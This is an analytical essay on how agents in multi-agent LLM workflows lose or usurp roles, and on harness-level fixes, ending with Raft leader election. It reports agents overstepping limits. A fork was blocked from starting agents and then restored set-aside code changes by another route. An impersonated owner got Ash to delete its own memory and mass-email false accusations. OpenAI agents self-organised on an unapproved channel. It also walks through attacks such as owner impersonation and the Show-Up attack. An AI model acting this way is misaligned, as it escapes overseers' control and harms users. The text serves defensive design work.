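*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* reports a much larger share, with a role or access problem in 393 of 3,211 failed runs (about 12%). But this category would include a run in which an agent kept to its role but couldn't open a file.

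| Source | What counts | Share | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | A message that fits the partner's role and not the agent's own | 5% to 70%, by model | Completed sales conversations |
| Luo and Laban | The same | 9% to 82%, by pairing | Conversations with an ordinary history |
| Cemri and colleagues | Breaking the responsibilities or limits of a role | 1.5% | All labelled failures |
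| *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* | Roles, permissions, access or division of labour causing poor coordination | 12% | Failed debates of more than one round |

No average of these numbers would mean anything. The last row shows how much depends on the denominator alone. The 3,211 runs received 15,087 failure labels between them, because one run can fail in several ways, and role and access problems make up 404 of those labels. That is 2.7%, much closer to the MAST figure, from exactly the same data. The 3,211 runs also exclude every debate that reached the right answer, so the 12% can't tell anyone how often a new run will have this problem. (Counts from bug reports have yet another base.)

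Even a single category can vary in meaning or reported frequency. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) treats "disobey role specification" as the nearest match for agents that probe the environment they run in, though this need not involve taking over anyone's role. *Maat* (2026), which proposes software checks on agents' roles, omits the frequencies of individual MAST failures because MAST's percentages changed between earlier drafts and the latest revision.

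### Drift or disobedience

An agent that has drifted no longer acts in its assigned role, while a disobedient agent identifies its role correctly but acts against it. If W1 starts the deployment, it may have drifted and be continuing the conversation as though it were the coordinator. Or it may be disobeying, if its output correctly describes it as a worker with no right to deploy but it deploys anyway to finish the job sooner. Restating the role might prevent the drift, but it would do little about the disobedience because the agent already has that information.

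Message transcripts rarely show which of these happened. MAST's definition covers both, and the ChatDev agent that ended the discussion could be an example of either. The judges in the echoing studies also looked only at the agents' messages to each other.

An agent's reasoning text helps a little in explaining why it dropped its role. In one supply purchase, the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 described the model as a customer agent and included a plan to ask suppliers for quotes. The agent then wrote a supplier's offer with prices and delivery terms. Nothing in the reasoning shows a choice to depart from the customer role, although this would be classified as disobedience under a simple test because the reasoning had the role right. Shekkizhar and colleagues caution that such text often looks like a justification added afterwards.

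Another approach is to ask the agent about its part without disturbing the conversation. Luo and Laban did something similar with their clients' personalities. At intervals, they gave a separate call to the same model the history so far and asked about the client's values, motivation and way of handling stress. They then measured how far the answers had moved from those given before the conversation began:

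drift = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ))

Here *A*₀ is the original answer, *A*ₜ is the answer at turn *t*, and *E* turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A score of 0 means the two lists point in the same direction, and the maximum is 2. Relabelling the history lowered this score by at most 0.042 on average, even though it removed all the echoing that the human raters could find. An agent may therefore be able to describe its own role quite well while playing another agent's. The study doesn't confirm this, because it doesn't compare the answers of clients that echoed with those of clients that didn't.

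The equivalent in a workflow would be to ask a copy of W1 what its role is and whether it may deploy. A wrong answer would point to drift, while disobedience would be more likely if a right answer were followed by a deployment. The question might remind the copy of its role, so a right answer would be weaker evidence than a wrong one.

Both labels also assume that the agent still has its instructions. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigated a long-running agent whose assigned persona was called Paul. The harness included Paul's description only in the first call to the model. Every later turn used a generic system prompt with the conversation history. When asked about its identity, the agent once treated "Paul" as the name of a bot and spoke as Claude, the underlying model. To someone reading only the conversation, this would look like drift. The researchers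 found the omission only when they inspected the software.

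## How the workflow itself puts an agent in the wrong role

The agent called Paul lost its persona because the harness sent the description only once. Harnesses also assemble the text a worker starts with, shorten it when it grows too long, deliver the worker's report, and sometimes resume the worker after it has finished. Any of these operations can drop the worker's role or give the worker the coordinator's.

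### A worker's life in Claude Code

Claude Code's agent teams, an experimental feature that is off by default, are a documented example of the whole life cycle. The lead starts each worker with a written prompt, and the worker also loads the project's standing instructions. While working, team members share a task list, and each has a mailbox file for incoming messages. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and a file lock stops two workers from claiming the same task at once.

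When a worker finishes, the harness sends the lead a notice with the worker's final answer, and the worker goes idle. A message from the lead can restart it even if it is no longer running. To shut a worker down properly, the lead sends a separate request, which the worker can accept or reject with an explanation. A worker that accepts finishes its current tool call before shutting down.

A worker can therefore keep running long after its task ends. Only the lead can start new team members, but Anthropic gives every worker that runs inside the lead's process a tool for messaging the others and, in sessions that use the task list, tools for creating and updating tasks. A worker that wrongly acts as coordinator therefore already has most of what it needs to assign work.

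### Starting prompts

The coordinator usually writes a worker's starting prompt, and language models are not very good at this. *PerspectiveGap* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 commercial models on 110 scenarios. Each scenario had two to six roles and a shuffled list of 7 to 13 pieces of information, such as the shared background or an instruction to write a particular file. In one task, the model listed the pieces each role needed, and in the other it wrote each role's prompt. A response passed only if every role got everything it needed and nothing else.

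The average pass rate was 17.2%. The table gives the best model from six of the ten companies in the study by Sun and colleagues.

| Model | Listing what each role needs | Writing the prompts | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55.5% | 68.6% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 37.3% | 26.8% | 32.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38.6% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26.8% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20.0% | 23.6% | 21.8% |
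| Grok 4.3 | 16.4% | 14.5% | 15.5% |

A response fails if even one piece is misplaced, so these scores sound worse than a count of errors would. In the listing task, models gave roles an average of about 2.2 unneeded pieces per scenario. GPT-5.5 gave about 0.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 0.25. Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed 80% of the time, so more than half of its responses must have failed only because they left something out.

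Some of the errors blur the line between roles. In one type of workflow, two agents write and criticise a plan in one file, while two others write and review a solution in another. Models sent the instructions for these files to the wrong agents at rates of 24% and 27%. They also left the shared background out of prompts that needed it, at rates of 12% to 45%, depending on the role and workflow type. Sun and colleagues point out that a coder who receives the reviewer's private tests can write code just to pass them, which defeats the purpose of having a separate reviewer.

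The benchmark scores prompts without running the workers, so it can't measure how often a bad prompt leads to role confusion. The researchers also wrote the answer key themselves, and their scorer matches phrases, so it may mark a good paraphrase wrong. The link from bad prompts to role confusion is still plausible, because the workers in *Web triggered agents spawning incorrect subagents* that carried out a whole plan had received that plan along with their own instructions.

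A coordinator's prompt can also be at fault. Microsoft's *Disposable agents, durable memory* describes Squad, a system for running teams of coding agents. Its coordinator's prompt grew to more than 2,000 lines, which obscured the rule about passing work to specialists, and the coordinator sometimes did the work itself. The developers shortened the prompt and put "You are a DISPATCHER, not a DOER" at both the top and the bottom. They give no failure rates from before or after the change, so its effect is hard to judge.

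### Forks and inherited history

According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a fork gets its parent agent's system prompt and tools as well as its conversation. Nearly everything in the fork's input therefore describes the parent's situation, and a short added notice has to override all of it. Anthropic's practical reason for this design is that identical input lets the fork reuse computation already stored for the parent, which makes it cheaper than a fresh worker that needs the same background.

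Marcano ran into the problem in April 2026 while building a framework for testing coding agents. The framework started a separate agent for each step of a test. After an automatic update to Claude Code, the command that had started a fresh worker started a fork instead. Marcano didn't notice at first because the session was new, so the forks had almost nothing to inherit, and the tests passed.

The same tests failed later, in a much longer session. By then the conversation contained failed runs, debugging and long passages about orchestration. The agent responsible for a test's first step tried to launch the other agents, as the coordinator would. Claude Code blocked the attempt, because a fork can't start further forks. The agent then restored some code changes that it had seen Marcano set aside earlier in the conversation, and nothing blocked that.

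Each fork began with a clear notice that the agent was a worker and must not start others. It included the line "You are NOT a continuation of that agent". In Marcano's logs, the failed agent read 242,237 tokens of inherited history. After the fix, which was to ask explicitly for a fresh worker, the agent read none. The same notice worked with a short history and failed with a long one, but this wasn't a controlled experiment, since the histories also differed in subject.

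The refusal also covered only one of the coordinator's powers. Claude Code had a specific rule that blocked the attempt to start agents, but restoring the code changes was an ordinary shell command. Forks have since become more common. Since version 2.1.302, Claude Code has been able to start them on its own by default, though users can turn this off.

A handoff that includes an agent's full history carries much the same risk. If C1 gave W3 its entire conversation, W3 would receive dozens of examples of C1 assigning work and perhaps one instruction not to assign work itself.

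### Compaction

When an agent works long enough to fill its context, the harness compacts the conversation, replacing most of it with a shorter summary so that the agent can continue. This can happen several times in an orchestrated workflow. In *Frustrated with aggressive context compaction before plan execution*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported from the logs that the longest orchestration sessions had each gone through four to seven compactions, roughly one every 220,000 to 260,000 tokens. The user complained that a session would settle on a plan and then lose it halfway through.

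Whether an agent's role survives when the harness summarises the conversation depends partly on where the role was stated. The system prompt normally isn't summarised, so a role stated there should be safe. But a coordinator often gives a worker its assignment in the first task message, along with the instruction to report back and stop, and that message is part of the conversation being summarised. The summary is likely to keep the plan, because later work depends on it, but it may omit "you are only responsible for the third service" as a detail.

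Repeated compaction makes an agent more likely to lose its role. Suppose each summary had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of dropping the role, and nothing restored it. After seven compactions, the chance that the role was gone would be 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%.

These losses are hard to notice. One developer stopped relying on Claude Code's compaction for long tasks because they couldn't easily see what the summary had kept, what it had discarded and which assumptions had survived (slhck.info, 2026). Microsoft describes a similar problem in Squad, where an agent may seem fine after compaction but lack the one reason behind an earlier decision. It may then take a next step that looks sensible but is based on incomplete information.

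Compaction can also leave a coordinator without a reliable list of its workers. Claude World's *Agent Teams* (2026) describes a lead that assigned the same work three times because it had lost track of its five workers. The article attributes such errors to a lead's tendency to move on after the first report, and says compaction can also cause them by removing the names and tasks of workers that are still running. This is weak evidence, because the article includes no transcript of the incident and Claude Code has changed a lot since February 2026. The mechanism is still believable, and it duplicates work without any worker leaving its role.

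### Reports and late messages

A worker's final report can read like an instruction from someone in charge, as W2's call to start the deployment does, so it matters how the harness labels it. Rehman and colleagues cite a case from Google's Agent Development Kit in which the software labelled agents' replies as user input, which led other agents to misread them.

Claude Code puts a header on each worker's report stating that any instructions or approvals inside it are the worker's own words and carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates Claude Code's own output. If a line starts with "Human:", for example, the scan inserts a backslash so that the line looks like ordinary text. Anthropic says the scan doesn't check whether the content is malicious. Because the header is text in the context, a later compaction could remove it and keep the report's conclusion.

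After a worker reports, the main danger is a late message, like the one that restarted the login worker. In Claude Code, such a message can restart even a worker that the coordinator deliberately stopped. Before version 2.1.304, a worker that got a message right after finishing could also lose the record of its most recent work, so it might treat a completed task as unfinished.

A revived worker can also return without its role. Users can define a role, such as security reviewer, in a file that contains its instructions and permitted tools. If that file belongs to a project folder the user hasn't marked as trusted, Claude Code won't reapply it when it brings back a team member. According to Anthropic, the worker then returns without the definition's instructions or tools and has only the tools Claude Code adds to every such worker, which are for messaging the others and managing tasks. Withholding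 an untrusted file is a sensible security rule, but here it leaves a specialist with only a coordinator's tools.

Restarting a whole session causes different problems. A bug report on Claude Code, *Agent Teams state is wiped on session restart*, described the team's configuration and task list disappearing, including after a crash. In the design Anthropic now documents, the task list survives, but the configuration, which records the team's members, is lost, along with any workers that ran inside the lead's process. The resumed lead has a list of tasks but has to work out from its own conversation who was doing them.

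### How W3 becomes a second coordinator

In the database example, several of these faults can combine without an attacker and without any one step looking badly wrong.

1. C1 starts W3 with instructions to change the third service, report back and stop. It also pastes in the whole migration plan as background.
2. W3's context fills up during testing, and the harness compacts it. The summary keeps the plan and the state of each service. It drops the sentences that made W3 a worker and named C1 as coordinator.
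3. W3 finishes, reports to C1 and goes idle.
4. An hour later, W2 asks W3 which date format it used. The harness wakes W3 with the summary and the question.
5. W3's context now describes a migration with one finished service, two unfinished ones, and a merge and deployment still to come. It puts W1 at an early stage, which was true when the harness wrote the summary. It names nobody as being in charge.
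6. W3 answers the question and carries on with the plan. It tells W2 that W1 has fallen behind and that W2 should take over W1's service.
7. W2 agrees. C1 is still running, W1 is still working, and two agents are now changing the same service in separate copies of the code.

W3's mistake in step 6 is understandable because its context looks like a coordinator's notes, and the obvious way to continue such notes is to assign the next task. Leaving out the plan in step 1, restoring the role after step 2, or refusing to wake W3 in step 4 would probably have prevented the mistake.

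C1 might not find out for some time. When one ordinary Claude Code worker resumes another in an interactive session, the resumed worker reports to the worker that resumed it, not to the main conversation. W3's answer would go to W2, and C1 would receive nothing until W2 reported. In an agent team, the lead would get a notice containing W3's final answer when W3 stopped again, but that answer might mention only the date format.

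The lock on Claude Code's task list wouldn't help either. It prevents two workers from claiming a task at the same moment, but W3 gave its order in a message. The harness could use checks such as fencing tokens to reject any request from W3 to merge or deploy, but those checks wouldn't stop W3 from asking W2 to edit code, which requires no special authority.

### What developers found in bug reports

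Nobody has measured how often this sequence occurs. The best available evidence on causes comes from the 36 role problems that Rehman and colleagues found in their sample of bug reports. They could identify a cause for 19 of them. Seven came from designing or running the workflow, six from creating or running an agent, five from connecting components, and one from configuration.

They found fixes for 17 cases. In five, developers corrected how the software set up the agent, and in another five they changed its configuration, which includes rewriting prompts. Three fixes changed the workflow, two improved error handling, and the remaining two changed the connection to a tool and the underlying infrastructure. Most of the known fixes therefore changed what an agent started with, which fits the argument that role errors often begin in the software around the model. But 17 is a small number,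 and developers probably find it easier to close a report about a faulty setting than one about a model that sometimes ignores its role.

Many of these errors were also much simpler than W3's. Two of them, for example, didn't produce a second coordinator. In one, CAMEL couldn't find a suitable role for an agent, so the run couldn't proceed. In the other, the AutoGen framework saved a user's messages in the chat history as the assistant's.

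The researchers classed none of the 19 known causes as memory problems, the category where a role lost in compaction would most naturally belong. Compaction could still be a cause, because the workflow category includes failures to pass instructions between agents. The researchers also counted 42 reports of lost context as memory issues, not role issues. Other categories also overlap with role issues. The mislabelled replies in Google's kit were classed as a communication issue, and a report of finished agents running a second time as a task management issue. All the reports predate 16 November 2025, so they can't reflect the newer versions of Claude Code described here.

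### Keeping the role outside the context

The most direct remedy is for the harness to keep its own record of each agent's role and treat the text in the agent's context as a copy. For W3, the record might contain "worker; third service; reports to C1; finished". Compaction can't damage this record because it isn't part of the conversation.

Claude Code's agent teams have something close to this in their configuration file. It lists each member's name and agent ID, and the lead's entry always has the type "team-lead". Workers can read the file, and Claude Code overwrites manual changes the next time it updates the team's state. But a worker's entry has no type if the lead didn't specify one, and the file doesn't last beyond the session. A workflow that has to continue after a restart would need to store the record somewhere more permanent.

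Squad stores each agent's role in a lasting file called a charter, which sets out what the agent owns, what it doesn't handle and how it should work with the others. The coordinator pastes the charter into the agent's prompt every time it starts the agent. The charters are kept in Git, which records every change, so people can see who altered a role and when. However, the sample settings that Microsoft published restrict where agents can write but still let them write anywhere in the folder that contains the charters. An agent could therefore change its own role, and people would only see the change in Git afterwards. A safer harness would let agents read the charters but not edit them.

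A recorded role helps only if it is in the agent's context, so the harness should insert it word for word after every compaction and restart rather than rely on the summary to include it. A system message is probably the best place for it, because reminders worked badly in the Salesforce study when the software added them to the agent's own messages.

The restored text should also cover other agents. In step 5, W3's summary was out of date about W1 and did not mention C1. If the harness had added "C1 is the coordinator and is running; W1 is working on the first service", W3 would have had far less reason to give W2 new work.

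Restoring everything would make prompts too long again, so the harness has to select what to restore. Squad's developers sorted stored notes by when an agent should load them. They loaded hard rules widely and left out old records unless needed. In their test, this cut the loaded text by about 55% without losing any of the information the test looked for. The test used only about 3,500 bytes of notes, so it is weak evidence of how the method would work in a long workflow. An agent's role, however, is short enough to load every time.

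The developer behind slhck.info prefers to skip compaction and give a new agent a handoff document, which a person can read and correct before the agent starts. This works well at a natural break in the job. It would be slow if W1, W2 and W3 each needed a new context several times a day, unless the harness filled in the roles from its record and a person checked only the rest of the document.

### Closing finished sessions

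W3 couldn't have reassigned anything if the harness had closed its session after step 3. Claude Code already does this for two built-in workers, one that searches code and one that gathers information for plans. They run once and return no ID, so the coordinator can't resume them. Claude Code also blocks agents' messages to a worker that the user has stopped, and tells the sender why. The same rule could apply to every worker whose report the coordinator has accepted.

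The drawback is losing a worker that already knows the material. In the example, W2 had a reasonable question and W3 was the obvious agent to ask. But W2 could send the question to C1, or C1 could start a new worker with W3's report, the relevant code and that one question. The new worker would need time to read the code and might miss something W3 had learned but not written down. Squad's developers accept this drawback. They treat agents as disposable and have each one write its decisions and lessons to files before it ends.

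The harness should also shut workers down itself. A shutdown request that a worker can reject is useful while work is in progress, because the worker may have a good reason to finish. But it is a poor safeguard against a worker that has confused its role, since an agent acting as coordinator could easily explain why the job still needs it.

Any of these settings can change without the user changing it. Marcano found that after an update, a familiar command produced a different type of worker. Marcano's tests now fail if any transcript contains the notice that Claude Code gives to forks. Marcano also recommends pinning the version of Claude Code and rerunning the tests before each upgrade. A similar test for the database workflow could let W3 finish, send it a late question and check whether anything wakes up.

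## How agents accept another agent's claim to a role

When W3 told W2 to take over W1's service, W2 could have asked C1 whether W3 was in charge, but it agreed instead. A worker that wrongly acts as coordinator can do fairly little until another agent goes along with it.

W3's claim was an honest error. In other cases, an agent relies on a false label that the harness or an operator gave another agent. Sometimes a person or an agent deliberately impersonates the coordinator. W2 would see only a name and some text in each case, but the remedies differ. Restoring W3's role after compaction would have prevented the honest error, but it would not correct a false label or stop an impostor.

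An agent can even mistake its own messages for another agent's. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes two weeks in February 2026 when twenty AI researchers used and attacked a group of agents. Each agent had its own memory, email, chat account and virtual machine. One agent, Flux, thought its own earlier chat messages came from a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so the two could compare. Another agent, Ash, explained the mistake correctly but didn't step in. Flux worked it out after about six minutes.

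### Model labels and misplaced trust

Mao and colleagues tested how labels affect which workers a coordinator trusts. Their benchmark, TrustFork, has 1,890 tasks, each with a coordinator and four workers. One worker has a private goal that leads it to ignore risks, follow an attack or seek authority, while the other three work for the user. The coordinator can't read or change files itself, so every change goes through a worker it chose.

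The coordinator picks a worker from a roster. Depending on the task, each entry shows only a letter, the worker's exact model, its tier (a top model or a cheaper one), or whether it belongs to the coordinator's own model family. In some tasks these labels are false, which changes what the coordinator sees but not which model does the work.

Model family seems to have influenced which worker got to check the work and which got to carry it out, even though it isn't a role. In one case, a user wanted to free disk space with an installed cleaning tool, whose script deleted every cache directory. The roster had the workers' family labels backwards. The coordinator let a worker wrongly labelled as a member of its own family run the script, while the worker that really belonged to that family only inspected the script. Another worker checked the result after the deletion, and the task still ended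 as a success.

The table compares true and reversed family labels for eight coordinators running in OpenCode, one of the study's three harnesses.

| What happened | True labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| The coordinator obtained the risky worker's response | 25.9% | 74.6% |
| The risky worker received part of the work | 62.3% | 77.7% |
| Its response became the main one | 23.8% | 31.7% |
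| Its response governed what the agents did | 18.1% | 25.3% |

The first two rows probably cover different sets of tasks, since a coordinator is unlikely to assign tasks to a worker more than twice as often as it receives replies. Changes within each row are therefore more informative than comparisons between rows.

Other labels mattered too. Swapping two workers' model names raised the share of tasks in which the risky worker received work from 64.2% to 79.1%. False tier labels had little overall effect on who received work, and the direction of the effect differed between coordinators. But the false labels raised the share of tasks in which the coordinator consulted the risky worker first from 12.3% to 33.9%.

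Mao and colleagues probably go too far in attributing these shifts to the labels alone. Each task also has a fixed mix of worker models, and in their published pairs of examples, the mix changes along with the label. In their family example, the risky worker gained authority after a false label placed it outside the coordinator's family, so a simple preference for that family can't explain the gain. The near-tripling in the first row is large enough that labels very likely matter, but testing the same four workers throughout would give a better estimate of how much.

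Coordinators also tended to keep relying on the risky worker after another worker had contradicted it. The next table shows how often they still acted on the risky worker's response. These rates combine all the label settings, so they don't isolate the effect of a false label.

| Coordinator | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.6% | not tested | 55.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.1% | not tested | 53.1% |
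| Kimi K3 | 92.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | not tested | not tested |
| GLM-5.2 | 77.0% | 66.7% | not tested |
| GLM-4.7 | 86.1% | 57.7% | not tested |
| Minimax-M3 | 77.7% | 48.0% | 65.3% |
| Minimax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 90.9% | 83.1% |

The average is 72.0%, but it is based on only 760 of the 27,826 valid runs, those in which a worker kept its authority after a contradiction. The 100% for Kimi K2.6 may therefore come from few cases. The two Kimi models also had the lowest scores for final harm in OpenCode, so trusting the wrong worker often did no lasting damage.

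In this benchmark, at least, a worker's confident manner was less of a problem than the roster. Among tasks with at least one unsafe response, the risk spread in 23.9% when the risky worker sought authority, compared with 26.2% when it ignored risk and 29.2% when it followed the attack.

Confirming the labels as genuine backfired as a remedy. With Minimax-M3 as coordinator, it raised the final harm score in all three harnesses, from 17.6 to 24.1 in OpenCode but by only 0.2 points in OpenClaw. Signed proof of identity can establish which worker is which, but not whether a worker's advice is sound. Hiding the labels worked better, improving 20 of 24 scores, though final harm still rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

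### Taking the owner's name

Shapira and colleagues report several deliberate impersonations. Their agents ran on OpenClaw, and each answered to an owner, the person who had set it up. One researcher changed their display name on the chat service Discord to "Chris", the name used by the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash saw that the user ID was still the researcher's and refused.

The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not see the earlier conversation or its own warnings about this person there, and it relied on the name and tone of the messages. Ash deleted the files that held its memory, tool settings and persona. The researcher was also able to rename the agent and reassign administrative access.

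Ash had already checked a user ID once, but nothing in the new channel prompted it to check again. In a later test, another researcher used the same trick to report an invented emergency, and Ash emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list. Shapira and colleagues suggest putting the owner's permanent ID in the agent's standing instructions. That would help on Discord, but an agent that also takes orders by email or through other services would need an equivalent for each.

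Agents resisted some other attempts. Doug and Mira, two agents with a different owner, received an email from a researcher who claimed to be that owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both rejected the claim. They then asked for confirmation through the owner's Discord account and received the reply, "I am still me, your creator." Their conclusion was correct, but this check did not support it, because an impostor in control of the account would have written the same thing.

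The two agents also treated each other's verdict as confirmation, although both relied on the same account. The agents rejected every other kind of proof the researcher offered, so an owner who really had lost the account could not have convinced them.

Claims disguised as official messages also failed. An agent refused to pass on a fake system update and resisted more than 14 variations of a message that used invented tags to grant special authority.

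The agents often complied without anyone claiming a role. Doug and Mira ran commands and moved files for people with no connection to their owner, as long as the request looked harmless. Ash gave one such person details of 124 emails after being told that time was running out. If W2 behaved like this, W3 could get its help by asking, without claiming to be the coordinator.

These cases show what can happen, but not how often. The researchers were looking for weaknesses and didn't document every failed attempt. Several of them tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. They also didn't follow OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people message an agent directly. Ash ran on Kimi K2.5, while Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6, but they faced different attacks, so the results don't show which model is harder to fool. Newer models have since replaced both.

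### When other workers back the claim

A worker in doubt could ask other workers who is in charge, but this helps only if they learned it from a source other than the agent claiming the role. *The Show-Up Attack*, a paper from October 2026, describes how a malicious worker can get around this check. The worker tells the supervisor that it coordinates some of the user's tasks, and asks the other workers to recommend involving it. The supervisor later gets the same advice from a worker that doesn't know about the attack, so the claim seems to have independent support even though all of it comes from the malicious worker.

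The same thing can happen without an attacker. If W3 has already told W1 that it is reassigning the work, W1 can honestly confirm this when W2 asks, but it would be repeating W3's claim. W2 could get an independent answer from C1 or from the harness's record of roles.

Mao and colleagues found some evidence that a separate source helps. Coordinators still preferred the risky response in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from a worker of the same model family, but in only 3.3% when the worker was from a different family. Using a different family doesn't guarantee that the source is independent, though, since two unrelated models can easily repeat the same false message.

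### Coordinators that nobody appointed

Agents may also follow a coordinator that no person or program chose. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, OpenAI agents on an unapproved channel chose their own names, and some became coordinators whose assignments others took up.

Training may be part of the explanation. In its technical report on the episode, OpenAI says it trains its leading models to communicate through a collaboration tool, which a model can use to start a few subagents, divide a task among them and exchange information. In rare cases during training, agents also learned to communicate by improvised means when the tool was off. OpenAI believes this began as a generalization from training with the tool, where working with other agents is beneficial.

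That claim is about collaboration. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson attributes a stronger view to OpenAI, that training models to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. An agent can collaborate without deferring; for example, W2 could share its date format with W3 but refuse to take orders from it.

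The relevant passage in OpenAI's report doesn't mention deference. Anderson also cites a conference talk by OpenAI researchers, which may be the source of the stronger claim. METR did not examine how the behavior arose in training, so its account can't settle the question.

A simpler possible explanation is that models learn to follow instructions whether or not they practise working in a team. Reid and colleagues had already warned that training generally doesn't teach models to question whoever gives the instructions. Developers could test this explanation by training two copies of a model, only one with subagent practice, and giving both an order from a worker with no authority. If the copies obeyed equally often, subagent training wouldn't be the cause. Neither OpenAI nor Anderson reports such a test.

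What developers should do depends partly on why models behave this way. Anderson would worry less about the behavior if it came largely from subagent training than if models had learned it as a general strategy for succeeding at tasks. Presumably, developers could change one kind of training more easily than they could remove a habit that helps models across many tasks.

### Too much trust and too little

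Making workers less obedient also causes problems. A coordinator gets work done by giving orders, and a worker that demanded proof for every order would stall. Anderson describes a similar tension in training, where agents should stay on their assigned task when a group pulls them towards another, but still let people correct them.

An agent can be too trusting and too suspicious at once. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher asked an agent named Doug to arrange a meeting with Doug's owner. Doug became suspicious and refused, but gave away the owner's private email address in the process.

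Suspicion can delay genuine work. In a hypothetical case, W1 receives 200 genuine orders from C1 and two from agents with no right to give them. If W1 refuses 5% of the genuine orders and accepts half of the false ones, the team gets ten needless delays and one wrongly assigned job. If W1 is stricter, refusing 10% of the genuine orders and accepting none of the false ones, the team gets ten more delays and one fewer wrong job. The extra delays are worth accepting if the job is a deployment but not if it only involves reading a file, so a worker's caution should depend on what it is ordered to do.

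Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues tested for this trade-off in *Multi-Agent Security Tax* (2025), simulating teams in which an attacker controlled one agent and used it to corrupt the others. Defences that made the agents warier reduced the spread of malicious instructions but also tended to make the agents worse at working together. The agents ran on models that are now old, but the trade-off is unlikely to have gone away.

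Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, varied trust directly. One agent held sensitive information and another asked for help with a task. The researchers set the first agent's trust in the second at 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and ran 1,488 exchanges across 19 scenarios, using four models. For each scenario *S* and trust level *τ*, they calculated an over-exposure rate:

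OER(*S*, *τ*) = exchanges that revealed more than the task needed ÷ all exchanges

In one scenario, an agent asked for an access code to repair part of a submarine. The other agent kept the code secret at low trust but often gave away some or all of it at high trust. Across the experiments, higher trust made the agents more successful at their tasks and also led them to reveal more than they should, by amounts that varied between models.

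This is less conclusive than it looks, because the trade-off is partly built into the design. The trust setting itself controlled how strictly the agent refused requests and how much detail it gave. The strictest version of the measure also counts any sensitive information as over-exposure, even if the task needs it. The agent asking for help did have the role it claimed, so Xu and colleagues measured what an agent reveals to a partner it trusts, not whether it can spot a false coordinator.

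In their defence tests, Mao and colleagues required a check before any worker changed files, again with Minimax-M3 as coordinator. In OpenCode, the score for missed risks fell from 24.9 to 13.4, and the loss of useful work fell from 14.8 to 9.8. However, final harm was almost unchanged, and the average time per task rose from 153 to 341 seconds.

In OpenClaw, the same rule worsened six of the eight scores. Coordinators saw a safer response in only 20% of tasks, compared with 65.6% in OpenCode, so they often had no safer response to use when checking. Telling W2 to be careful would have the same weakness if W2 could not reach C1.

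When there is evidence to check against, checks are much more useful before an agent acts. In tasks where all four workers responded and some evidence contradicted a response, the risk still spread in 13.4% of cases if the coordinator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. The best time for W2 to question W3's order was therefore before opening W1's code.

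None of these experiments sent the same workers both genuine and false orders and counted how many of each they obeyed, so we don't yet know how suspicious a worker should be. The trade-off between obeying false orders and refusing genuine ones is worst when a worker has to guess who sent a message from the name on it and its tone. If the harness labeled the order as coming from W3, and W3 as a worker, W2 could refuse it without becoming less likely to obey C1.

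## How distributed systems keep to one leader, and how they end up with two

A harness that labels W3 as a worker also needs a correct record of who the coordinator is. Suppose that record names C1, and the harness has received nothing from C1 for five minutes. C1 may have crashed, it may be waiting for a slow reply from its model, or it may be working normally while the network loses its messages. The harness cannot tell which from the silence alone.

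If C1 has crashed and the harness keeps waiting, the job stops. But if the harness starts a replacement, C2, when C1 was only slow, the job has two coordinators. A longer wait makes this rarer but can't rule it out, because C1's next message could always arrive just after the deadline.

Engineers who build databases and file servers faced this problem decades before anyone ran teams of AI agents. In their better solutions, they accept that guesses about whether a leader is slow or dead will sometimes be wrong, and they try to limit the damage.

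### Election by majority in Raft

Raft is a widely used method for electing a leader among servers. Ongaro and Ousterhout (2014), in *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm*, designed it for groups of servers that each keep a copy of the same log of commands. The leader decides what goes into the log, and the other members copy it. Five members is a typical number. An election runs as follows:

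1. The leader regularly sends every member a short message, called a heartbeat.
2. A member that receives nothing for a set time, the election timeout, becomes a candidate. It raises its epoch number by one (Raft's own word for an epoch is "term"), votes for itself and asks the others for their votes.
3. Each member gives at most one vote per epoch, to the first acceptable candidate that asks. It refuses a candidate with an older epoch or a less up-to-date log.
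4. A candidate with votes from a majority of the whole group becomes leader and starts sending heartbeats.

One epoch can't have two leaders, because a leader needs votes from a majority of members and each member can vote only once per epoch. If A wins epoch 8 in a group of five members, A to E, with votes from A, B and C, then E can't also win it, because E would need three votes and only D and E have votes left. In a group of any size, two majorities add up to more than the whole, so they must share at least one member, who would have to vote twice. Members save their votes to disk before replying, so a member that crashes and restarts can't vote again in the same epoch.

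An election can end without a winner if several members become candidates at once and split the votes. Raft makes this unlikely by giving each member a random timeout, for example between 150 and 300 milliseconds. Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged split votes. When all the timeouts were identical, electing a new leader consistently took more than ten seconds. With 5 milliseconds of randomness, the median time without a leader was 287 milliseconds.

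The proof assumes that all members use the same membership list. Suppose a group of A, B and C is adding D and E. If A and B still use the old list, they are two of three and can elect A. If C, D and E already use the new list, they are three of five and can elect E in the same epoch. Raft prevents this by requiring a separate majority from each list during the change. Agent teams gain and lose workers all the time, so majority votes among agents would need the same safeguard.

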